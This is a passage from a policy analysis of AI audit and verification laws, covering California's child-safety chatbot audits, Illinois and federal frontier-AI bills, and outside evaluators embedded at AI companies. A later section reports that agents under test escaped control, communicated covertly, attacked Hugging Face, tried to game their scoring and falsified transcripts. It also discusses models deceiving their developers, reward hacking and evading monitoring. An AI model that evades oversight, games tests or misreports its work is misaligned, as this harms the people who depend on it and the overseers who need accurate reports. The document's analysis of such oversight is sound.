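Another clause in AB 1405 could cause trouble even then. AB 1405 does not "impede, delay, or otherwise affect" an audit required by any other statute that becomes operative before AB 1405's "effective dates". If "effective dates" means 1 January 2027, when both laws take effect, the clause doesn't cover Adam's Law. If it includes 1 January 2029, when registration becomes compulsory, an operator could argue that its child safety audits are permanently exempt from AB 1405's rules. A court would probably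 reject that argument, because the Legislature seems to have shortened the audit section of Adam's Law on the assumption that AB 1405 would supply the missing rules. A short amendment before 2029 would remove the doubt.

### Applying the audit to the Raine allegations

Adam's Law at least partly addresses each of the five kinds of failure in the Raine complaint, but an auditor who sees only documents would find some much more easily than others.

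The audit would probably be most useful for investigating the allegation that nobody at OpenAI acted when its moderation system flagged Adam's messages. The auditor could ask for the written procedure and for records of what staff did about flagged accounts, which would reveal whether a company had no procedure. But the law requires action only when the operator "determines" that a threat is credible and imminent. A company could set that threshold so high that few flags met it, and the auditor could still truthfully report that the company had followed its policy. The records would also omit dangers that the system never flagged, as allegedly happened with the last image Adam uploaded.

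Alerts to parents have the same problem. The Youth AI Safety Institute had to test linked accounts to find out that ChatGPT's alerts didn't always arrive, and an auditor could read an accurate description of the alert system without learning this.

The wording of Adam's Law makes harmful content difficult to audit. The operator must take measures against *encouraging* self-harm, and its crisis protocol must address statements that *promote* it. But a chatbot can supply dangerous information in a neutral tone, and the Raines chiefly allege that ChatGPT supplied information. SB 243 requires a broader protocol, which must prevent suicide and self-harm content in general, but the child safety audit covers compliance only with Adam's Law. The auditor would have to address neutrally worded information through the risk assessment, which includes foreseeable physical harm.

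The auditor would then look at the company's tests. GPT-4o's reported perfect score on self-harm requests came from single questions, so an experienced auditor would ask for results from longer conversations. A less experienced one might accept the score, and the law requires neither tests of longer conversations nor a minimum score.

The time limits would reduce heavy use. If Adam averaged 3.7 hours a day, as his parents allege, a two-hour daily limit would have cut his use almost in half. An auditor could confirm from the settings and usage records that the limit works. The limit would do less to stop safeguards from weakening as a conversation grows. At the pace the Raines allege, one hour of use could include more than 100 messages. Because Adam was 16, he could also have returned to the same conversation the next day, so it could have kept growing despite the limit.

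The law deals directly with the allegation that ChatGPT advised Adam against confiding in his mother. An auditor could check that the company's instructions to the model forbid such advice and that the company tests for it. But the auditor would need to test the model's behaviour, or see the company's results from a good behavioural test, to know how often the model gives such advice anyway.

The auditor could check that the company receives the operating system's age signal and applies the right settings, but the signal is only as accurate as the age somebody entered on the phone. The Attorney General's proposed rules are stricter for users who arrive through a web browser. Eichen and Leong note that these rules do not accept a user's own statement of age. A teenager with a false age may therefore be harder to detect on a phone than on a website. The auditor would need to run tests with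 real teenagers, or compare users' recorded ages with other evidence, to estimate how many teenagers the company misses.

The act doesn't forbid auditors to open an account and test the public product. The auditor must report whether the operator "adhered" to its policies, and a careful auditor might conclude that documents alone can't show that. But the operator chooses and pays the auditor, and thousands of test conversations cost more than a review of files, so an operator that only wants to satisfy the law will probably buy the file review. The Legislature could change this by giving auditors a right to test the product from teenage accounts and requiring them to publish the failure rates.

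### How the law came about

Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 1119, also wrote SB 243, which Newsom approved in October 2025 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025). Early versions of SB 243 required third-party audits. TechNet told the Assembly committee that the Legislature removed this requirement after companies explained the cost of compliance and the risk to their confidential information.

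Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have banned companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm, among other things. In his veto message, Newsom said this could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on children's use of the products. The concern was reasonable, because almost any language model is capable of a harmful reply. But a limit on how often a chatbot may give such replies would have avoided that problem. Newsom promised to work on a new bill that built on SB 243.

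Common Sense Media, which had sponsored AB 1064, then joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure, the *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026). It would have required independent audits that were reported to the state, and a way for parents to learn that a child had expressed an intent to self-harm. A coalition of child safety and civil society groups objected to its contents and to OpenAI's role in writing its own regulations. Children Now, a child advocacy group, complained of "numerous loopholes" and weak enforcement. The sponsors put the measure on hold.

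Padilla's bill, SB 1119, and its Assembly companion, AB 2023, built on the measure's framework. AB 2023 moved to the Senate's inactive file on 30 August 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2023* (2026), and the Senate gave SB 1119 final approval the next day, 39 to 0. OpenAI took part in negotiations over the bill. Forlini's *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (2026) treats this as a change in the company's approach to state regulation.

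Successive drafts published by CalMatters (2026) show that the bill lost several of its stronger provisions. At one stage over the summer, it gave operators a general duty to ensure that their chatbots did not pose an unreasonable risk of harm to minors. This was the closest the bill came to an outcome standard, and it would have given auditors a reason to examine the chatbot's safety as well as the operator's paperwork. Earlier versions also let families seek punitive damages and required auditors to send their reports directly to the Attorney General, who would have published a yearly report on them.

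The June version went further on audits. It would have required annual audits under standards set by the Attorney General and allowed qualified researchers to study anonymised audit data.

The drafts don't show who asked for each cut. Public cost may explain some of them, since the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) had warned in May of major annual costs for the Attorney General's report. But cost can't explain why the operator now writes the summary, because the auditor could have sent the state a finished report at little extra expense.

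### Objections and replies

Several child advocates thought the bill was too weak. The Children's Advocacy Institute and Parent Collective wanted California to borrow from a New York bill that built on AB 1064, and CFT, a teachers' union, wanted a clear ban on chatbots that simulate intimacy, affection or friendship with children. The final law covers simulated romance and claims of a special relationship, but a chatbot can still behave like a friend. This compromise seems defensible, because a cold chatbot could also do harm, but auditors will have to decide when a friendly chatbot is encouraging emotional reliance.

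Industry objected mainly to the audits. In the California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), a coalition of trade associations called the bill an important step in the right direction but opposed it unless the Legislature amended it. The coalition later argued that audits were burdensome and ineffective, and that European law had produced a continuous loop of audits. TechNet added that outside audits do not necessarily make products safer than strong internal evaluation.

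GPT-4o's perfect score on an internal evaluation was misleading, which is the obvious reply to TechNet's objection. But an auditor who only reads the company's evaluations could be misled in the same way, so the objection is more persuasive against the audit that California adopted than against independent behavioural tests.

TechNet also argued that a two-hour daily limit makes little sense for a 17-year-old who uses a general assistant for schoolwork. A parent can raise the limit, but only after linking accounts, and many parents don't know that their children use chatbots. Some teenagers will lose help with homework or claim to be adults. A limit that applied only to personal conversations would avoid this, but the company would have to classify every conversation, and Adam himself started by using the chatbot for homework.

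The coalition also objected that no company could know what counts as severe psychological harm to a "reasonable child", because children differ so much. Courts routinely apply similar standards to adults, so the phrase is workable in a lawsuit. It is less useful to an auditor, who must decide before anyone has been harmed and without court decisions as a guide.

Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, asked for audits every two years instead of every year, and for protections that covered users of all ages. The Legislature accepted the first request and responded to the second by letting operators choose between checking ages and protecting everyone. Protecting everyone would spare users from handing over identity documents or submitting to facial analysis, but few companies are likely to choose it because adults would then have the same time limits as children unless the operator actually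 knew they were adults.

The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which also supported the bill, wanted to stop companies from training their models on children's conversations. The final law allows a company to use a child's information to "provide or maintain" the service, to protect safety and to comply with the law. Companies may well argue that training is part of maintaining the service.

### Free speech and federal law

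A constitutional challenge to the act would probably rely on the First Amendment. American Innovators Network argued that a ban on excessive flattery in an earlier version of the bill was vague enough to invite censorship. The Assembly committee's staff replied that a machine has no free speech rights. They cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who suggested in a 2024 Supreme Court case that constitutional protection may weaken when a system's decisions are less closely tied to a person's. The committee's analysis also quotes scholars who think that a model may convey its makers' speech when they have carefully shaped it to express their views. A company that writes detailed rules for how its chatbot should discuss suicide might argue that it has shaped the chatbot in this way.

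The audit clause is probably safer from a court challenge than the list of forbidden behaviour, because it mostly regulates record-keeping and oversight. If a court struck down part of the list, the act's severability clause would let the rest of the act stand, but the audits would cover fewer duties.

Congress could also override Adam's Law. On the day Newsom signed it, MLex (2026) reported that he and major AI companies were pressing for national standards but that federal legislation remained stalled. Adam's Law includes a clause that exempts operators from any requirement that would make them violate federal law. The clause would resolve conflicts between particular state and federal rules, but it would not preserve the audit requirement if Congress barred states from regulating chatbots altogether.

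## Illinois and the federal bills: compulsory verification of the largest AI developers

Two months before Newsom signed Adam's Law, Illinois made outside audits compulsory for a different group of companies. The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, addresses catastrophic risk and applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the third state to regulate these developers, after California and New York, and the first to make them hire an outside auditor. In Congress, two texts from the same pair of sponsors would go further by having the federal government license IVOs.

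### The Illinois act

Illinois requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, protecting its systems from attack and managing the models it uses internally, and to update it every year, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). A developer that earned more than $500 million in the previous year must also hire an independent third party to audit its compliance annually. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

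The act has rules on the auditor's access and on reporting, keeping and publishing the results, so outsiders should learn more from an Illinois audit than from one under California's AB 1405, which lets the company keep the report private. But this is a compliance audit, so its value depends heavily on what the company has promised to do. A developer with a vague framework would pass more easily than one with a demanding framework.

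The framework deals with catastrophic risk, so an auditor could give OpenAI a clean report without looking at how ChatGPT answers a suicidal teenager.

### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, license IVOs. Every developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have to retain one. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, these IVOs would check that the developer follows its own framework, as in Illinois, and also judge whether the framework is good enough.

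The developer would choose its IVO from those CAISI had licensed. It would have to give the IVO sufficient access to company materials, and the IVO would report its audits to CAISI. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* says the audits would take place twice a year. If an IVO found a violation, it could refer it to the US Attorney General and to any state attorney general who had opted in. The attorneys general could ask a court for an injunction or fines of up to $1 million a day.

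The draft drew criticism from both parties. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes a House Democratic commission on AI as saying that the draft "does not meet the enormity" of the task. The draft would also override, for three years, state laws that specifically target AI model development. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

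### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan then turned the part on frontier developers into a separate bill, with four co-sponsors. The House received it on 23 July as H.R. 9925 and referred it to two committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), no AI bill had reached the House floor by 17 September.

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) requires each "large" developer to hire an auditor every year to check whether the developer follows its own framework. A developer is large if it has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the past three years. The auditor may see all materials, records, staff and systems that it reasonably needs, though the developer may require it to read documents on the premises and may restrict its notes. The auditor's report must describe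 any material departures from the framework, the developer's internal controls, the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, must also retain an IVO. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license the IVO. The developer again chooses the IVO and presumably pays it. The bill forbids developers from tying an auditor's pay to the results but has no such rule for IVOs. The Under Secretary must write conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs and could include a similar ban.

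An IVO has the same broad access and must report at least every six months. Its report goes to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't soften it first, whereas under Adam's Law the operator writes the summary that goes to the state. The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO what it will do about any problems, and the IVO has another seven days to say whether that is enough. If new information later undermines a favourable finding, the IVO must report that within seven days.

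The bill also lets the government judge IVOs by their results, which Hadfield and Clark considered essential and California's SB 813 doesn't require. The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if the models it verified turn out not to be safe enough. The IVO can keep its licence if it found the fault and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer didn't carry out. The government can check an IVO's work before a disaster happens by ordering an extra assessment to reproduce an earlier finding. It could have one IVO repeat another's work, which would be a good way to catch a lenient one.

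"Safe enough" is defined oddly, though. A model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected loss is $1 billion a year, so on a simple reading the model would pass if its benefits came to $2 billion a year. Many people would not accept that risk. An IVO would also have to estimate the benefits, which could range from new drugs to cheaper software, and an expert in biological weapons has no special ability to do that.

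Fathom describes the June draft as requiring an independent crash-test of the product. The text of the FRONTIER Act is less definite. It requires the IVO to assess the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards, and it requires licence applicants to explain their benchmarks and methods. A good IVO would use its access to test the model, but the bill leaves the minimum requirements for an assessment to later rules, which could allow a review based mostly on documents and interviews.

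Nobody could sue a licensed IVO over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, except for death or serious injury due to wilful misconduct. A small testing group could never pay the damages from a catastrophe, and might not take the work without this protection. But the protection also means that careless IVOs risk little beyond their licence. Hadfield and Clark had warned about credit rating agencies, which had similar protection before 2008.

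### Who could stop a dangerous release

None of the three laws and bills requires developers to get a verifier's approval before releasing a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend the model for 45 days on a preliminary finding, and for 90 days at a time on a full one. Breaking such an order could cost a company $10 million a day, and people who did so wilfully could go to prison.

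A bad finding that falls short of an imminent risk has weaker consequences. The developer can face fines for refusing access, missing a report or misleading the government, but the bill doesn't plainly require it to carry out the IVO's recommendations. The developer could say it disagreed, publish the redacted report and release the model anyway. Fear of public embarrassment might prevent this, and the Under Secretary might be able to write stricter rules.

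AI companies have made their own proposals. Anthropic's June 2026 framework would require developers to hire an independent evaluator, who would publish a review of the developer's risk report (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic also argues that there should eventually be a way to block or deter dangerous deployments. Under the options it offers, an agency could impose fines or ban further releases itself, or it could have to persuade a court first. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in an essay that month that "the government should have the power to block or deter deployment", the Arizona Daily Star reported.

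OpenAI's blueprint, also from June, would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release. But according to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a critique published by the Institute for Security and Technology, CAISI couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. A slow or understaffed agency would therefore have little effect.

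| Proposal | Verifier | Who chooses the verifier | What can happen after a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Independent auditor | Developer | Attorney general seeks penalties for violations |
| Great American AI Act | IVO licensed by CAISI | Developer | Attorneys general ask a court for fines or an injunction |
| FRONTIER Act | IVO licensed by an Under Secretary of Commerce | Developer | Commerce Secretary suspends the model if the risk is imminent |
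| Anthropic's framework | Qualified evaluator, possibly licensed | Developer, or random assignment in high-stakes cases | Agency fines the developer or blocks releases, perhaps only through a court |
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI before release, plus a yearly private audit | Developer chooses the private auditor | CAISI advises but can't block |

Anthropic's framework is the only one in the table that directly addresses the problem of companies shopping for a lenient verifier. It suggests that the government could rate evaluators on the rigour of their published reasoning and assign the best ones to developers at random, and that a common industry fund could cover the cost. At first, however, the framework would let companies choose their own evaluators.

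The framework also says that compliance should not give a developer immunity, a safe harbour or a presumption against liability. Ball's proposal and the early drafts of SB 813 needed such protections to persuade companies to volunteer. A compulsory scheme doesn't need them, so a family could keep all its rights in court.

### Fathom's dividing line

Fathom thinks verification should be voluntary for harm to persons and property but compulsory for catastrophic risk, because the stakes there are "too high to leave participation optional". The case for treating the two differently is fairly strong in general. A company can't compensate the victims of a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth, so the threat of lawsuits deters it too little. There may also be no chance to learn from a first mistake. With ordinary injuries, victims can sue, insurers can charge careless companies more,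 and customers can go elsewhere.

Teenage self-harm fits the second description badly. The customer is a teenager who may have hidden the conversations from everyone. OpenAI and Character.AI both added safeguards after families sued, so the threat of lawsuits has some effect. But a family has to discover the conversations and then prove that they contributed to the death.

The federal definition of catastrophic risk excludes these deaths, however many there are. The definition in the FRONTIER Act covers only a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve help with a weapon, certain crimes committed by the AI without human oversight, or escape from human control. The hypothetical fault described earlier, which causes two extra deaths a year for every million teenage users, would kill 60 people a year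 in a chatbot with 30 million teenage users, and none of those deaths would meet the definition.

Whether verification should be compulsory depends on whether anyone can detect the harm and make the company pay for it. By that test, self-harm is closer to the catastrophic risks than Fathom's division suggests. Fathom could reply that harm spread over a year gives people time to notice and fix the fault, whereas nobody can stop a single disaster halfway through. That would be a good reason if people did notice, but the yearly totals would hide the hypothetical fault, so it could last as long as the product.

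California acted on a similar conclusion when it made child safety audits compulsory for many chatbots. But its auditors have no right to test the chatbots, which shows the limits of compulsion. A voluntary IVO that ran thousands of test conversations could tell parents more about the products it tested than California's auditors can, but it would tell them nothing about operators that chose not to take part. A state could combine compulsory audits like California's with the access, direct reporting and revocable licences in the FRONTIER Act.

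Such a law would probably survive the federal bill. The FRONTIER Act would displace state rules on catastrophic risk, and the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) lists the Illinois act among them. But the bill expressly preserves state laws that protect minors from AI, including rules on content that promotes self-harm. The June draft protected such laws less clearly. It preserved laws on the use of AI and product liability claims, but not laws on model development, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026). A company might have argued that a safety assessment before a chatbot's release counts as development.

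### Too few auditors and no agreed standards

Illinois requires an audit by "a profession that does not exist", according to a newspaper column republished for accountants in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026). Anthropic also concedes there is no mature field of independent evaluators yet.

However, Khan counts only about five frontier developers in the United States, so a handful of good teams might be enough to check them, and some outside evaluators already work inside these companies. Illinois has left 18 months between the signing of its act and the first audits. The FRONTIER Act is more cautious and would not require developers to retain an IVO until a year after the government licenses the first one with room for a client. IVOs can also subcontract specialised work. But if no applicant qualified for a licence, the duty to retain an IVO would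 never begin.

Having so few clients could also make IVOs lenient. If three IVOs shared five developers, an IVO with two clients would lose half of its verification income if one left. An accountancy firm with hundreds of clients has much less reason to be lenient when one complains. The government might also hesitate to revoke an IVO's licence if only two others could take over its work. The FRONTIER Act would have Congress's auditors report each year on the number, capacity and independence of IVOs, which would at least reveal the problem.

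The lack of agreed standards is harder to solve by waiting. The only generally recognised framework for managing AI risk is a voluntary one that the National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2023, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Khan points out that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control, or how far AI is speeding up its own development. CDT says experts disagree about which risks matter most and how they might arise.

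Supporters of the FRONTIER Act see this as a reason to license verifiers. Daniel King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, argues that the bill can adapt because it doesn't write detailed technical standards into law. Freedman makes the same case for Fathom, saying that fixed rules won't work. They are right that Congress should not choose the tests. But somebody must still decide whether an IVO's methods are good enough, a question specialists have not settled in years. The bill gives the Under Secretary only 180 days to write the licensing rules, and a new office would struggle to settle the question in that time.

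Khan warns that OpenAI's blueprint, which would also override state laws, could leave a period with neither state rules nor a working federal system if Congress ends the state rules too early. The FRONTIER Act could create a similar gap. It has no clause that delays its effect on state laws, but its own compliance audits could start as late as a year after it passed, and the IVOs' work would start even later. Congress could avoid the gap by keeping each state audit in force until a federal one replaced it.

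Methods for measuring self-harm risk are more developed than those for some of the risks these bills cover. Clinicians can read a chatbot's reply and say whether it discourages a teenager from getting help, and Transluce has run such tests on dozens of models. Nobody can yet run equivalent tests for loss of control with much confidence. If immature methods don't rule out compulsory checks on catastrophic risk, they shouldn't rule out compulsory checks on chatbots for self-harm risk either.

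### Protecting the largest companies

Compulsory verification could protect the companies that can afford it from new competitors. Khan compares the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's blueprint to a tollbooth that a startup reaches just as it begins to compete at the frontier. It is reasonable to suspect this of any rule that a leading company proposes for its own industry.

The federal sponsors answer that the bill doesn't cover startups. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, described its targets as a "handful of companies" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Congressman Jay Obernolte's office. The bill's thresholds support this. A company that has spent $1 billion on AI can probably afford an annual audit, and only the largest companies would need an IVO.

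High thresholds, by contrast, can miss dangerous models. A developer that had spent $10 billion but hadn't yet earned $5 billion would not need an IVO, whatever its model could do. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them, even if dangerous models became much cheaper to train. Anthropic suggests eventually moving to a threshold based on what a model can do. For chatbots, the number of teenage users might be a better measure, since a small company can run a popular companion app on another company's model.

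### Testing by a public agency

If there are only about five developers to examine, the government could do it. Khan thinks public testing might be faster to set up and more independent than a private market. The government already has classified intelligence and experts on biological and nuclear weapons that a private tester would struggle to match. A bill proposed by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would make developers submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

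Trahan's office replies that private organisations are "inherently more agile" than a federal regulator. Hadfield and Clark made a similar argument, but mainly about inventing new tests for a large and varied industry. It is less persuasive for five companies, especially when the law requires IVOs to wait for a federal licence and follow federal rules.

Money and staff are a more serious obstacle. CAISI has a budget of $15 million a year, and the June draft would authorise $100 million and let it pay experts more than the normal federal scale. If CAISI spent half of that $100 million on testing five developers, it would have $10 million a year for each, which could pay for a capable team, but the developers could still offer those experts far more. A public agency can also face political pressure to approve a favoured company or punish an unpopular one, while a private IVO mainly worries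 about losing clients.

Under Anthropic's middle position, government evaluators would start alongside private ones and might eventually replace them. The work could also be divided by subject. Weapons tests depend on government secrets, so there is a good case for public testers in that area. Self-harm tests depend on clinicians and access to teenage accounts, and private groups have already shown that they can do them. A state could leave most self-harm testing to private verifiers but run a small set of secret test conversations itself. Comparing its results with theirs would give it some evidence of which verifiers were lenient, without waiting for a death.

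## METR and other outside evaluators inside AI companies

The Illinois audits do not begin until 2028, but outside evaluators already work inside some of the largest AI companies by private agreement. No government licenses them. Each company chooses whom to admit and what to show them, and can usually remove some of what they write before the public sees it.

The practice grew out of more limited testing. OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged tests on subjects such as deception, cyberattacks and planning laboratory work. An incident in the summer of 2026 gave evaluators a strong argument for much greater access.

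### The Hugging Face inquiry

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped its control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI invited three outsiders to study how the agents had behaved: two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, and one from Redwood Research.

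The investigators first spent two days at OpenAI. They pointed out gaps in the data in their early reports, and OpenAI invited them back twice to see more, for six days in all. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had worked out how to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. They had also falsified parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated.

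OpenAI defined the period the inquiry covered. The scope left out OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat, so the public can learn a lot from the inquiry about what the agents did, but not whether OpenAI has fixed the problem. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information. It limited the public version to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, but METR says that the redactions it had not already described removed nothing important to its conclusions.

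METR took no fee, but it accepted free credits for OpenAI's models and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth. The investigators had far more text than three people could read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and METR warns that these agents were often unreliable. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) points out that the inquiry used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. Models from the same family might share blind spots, which is a reason to have people check a sample of the model's work.

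A serious inquiry can be expensive even when the investigators charge nothing. The computing, at $400,000, probably cost more than the time of three people over a few weeks. METR could have afforded it, since it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, but a small verifier could not afford to do this often.

It is less clear that the credits made METR dependent on OpenAI. If METR had paid, the money would have gone to the company under investigation, and using another developer's models would have required OpenAI to let a competitor's system process its confidential transcripts. A public fund could pay instead, but the money would still go to OpenAI.

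METR describes a more serious kind of dependence in a footnote. It needs good working relationships with AI companies, and it knew that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. METR says these considerations affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its substantive claims. A verifier with no fee at stake can therefore still have a reason to be gentle, because it needs the company to let it in again. Changing who pays the verifier, as researchers did with pollution auditors in Gujarat, would not remove that reason.

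### Why evaluators want to be inside

Apollo Research, which specialises in testing whether models covertly work against their developers, argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face problem. The record supports this. Apollo had assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for deception and sabotage that same July, but OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the model that mainly drove the attack was a research prototype the company never intended to release.

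Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model, and that a model may realise it is being tested. Apollo proposes embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within the company with the same access as employees.

### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026 the leaders of several AI companies endorsed embedded evaluators. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Under the terms in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the team has company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports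 that the team has six people.

Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions only in narrow categories that it set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. Anthropic says an independent evaluator should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

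Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks. The comparison is fair in terms of access, but a bank examiner works for a public agency with legal powers over the bank, and the bank can't ask the examiner to leave. METR has no such powers and is there because Anthropic invited it.

On 5 November, METR published its first large assessment under high access, an estimate of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for catastrophic risk because faster progress leaves less time to make each model safe. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews. METR again took no payment but used free computing. The team concluded that Anthropic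 is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them.

Readers can't check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR says that it could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Anthropic could redact anything non-public from this assessment, a much broader right than the one it announced in October. An older agreement may have applied, since the work began in August.

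The redactions may all have been proper, since a competitor could use details of how Anthropic trains its models. But METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the public has to trust METR's choice among them. METR did list the important evidence it could not discuss, so readers at least know what is missing.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The agreements focus on models during training and internal use. METR's part concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the training rewards success. Transluce's part includes reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing the task properly.

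| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI's controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and probably its monitoring systems later | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks from early December, with one public report |
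| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists the pilot's terms. OpenAI pays no fee but covers the computing costs. It must approve each member of Transluce's team, and it decides whether to grant any further access Transluce requests. Transluce controls the wording of its report, but OpenAI sees the report first and can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which sits above the company's managers, will receive the full, unredacted findings.

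Apollo's agreement with OpenAI has an unusual rule, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), that Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from careless remarks and misunderstandings, but also gives it some control over what its staff reveal. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

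OpenAI can ask for delays too. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by September the company's principles for assessors included time to fix a problem before publication. Security researchers commonly allow this time because announcing an unrepaired weakness helps attackers. The argument for delay is weaker for some chatbot faults. If alerts to parents weren't arriving, telling parents at once would help them protect their children, and attackers would gain little.

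### What each side says about independence

Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors but argues that the company has fallen short of a promise. On 12 September its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators with employee-level access. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to that. It calls the pilot a first step and expects broader access in early 2027, though it and OpenAI have not settled the details.

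Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's part looks like contract work, since its main readers are OpenAI's researchers. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined. The work may well improve OpenAI's models, but that makes Goodfire more like an adviser than a verifier.

More than 100 researchers and other specialists signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published in September. They want evaluators to have full editorial control, to do no other significant business with the company and to take no payment that depends on their findings. Free computing credits would meet the last condition. A company's right to redact any non-public information is harder to reconcile with full editorial control, even if the company uses it sparingly.

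The companies have reason to be cautious. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models in one, and probed METR's systems in the other. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but an evaluator with an employee's access would be an attractive target.

An evaluator may be right to accept narrow terms, because it might otherwise see nothing. But if one group holds out for better terms, the company can invite another that doesn't, so companies can shop for a lenient verifier even when they don't pay for the evaluation. A common minimum, such as the one in the letter, would help only if most good evaluators refused to work below it.

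### AVERI and its assurance levels

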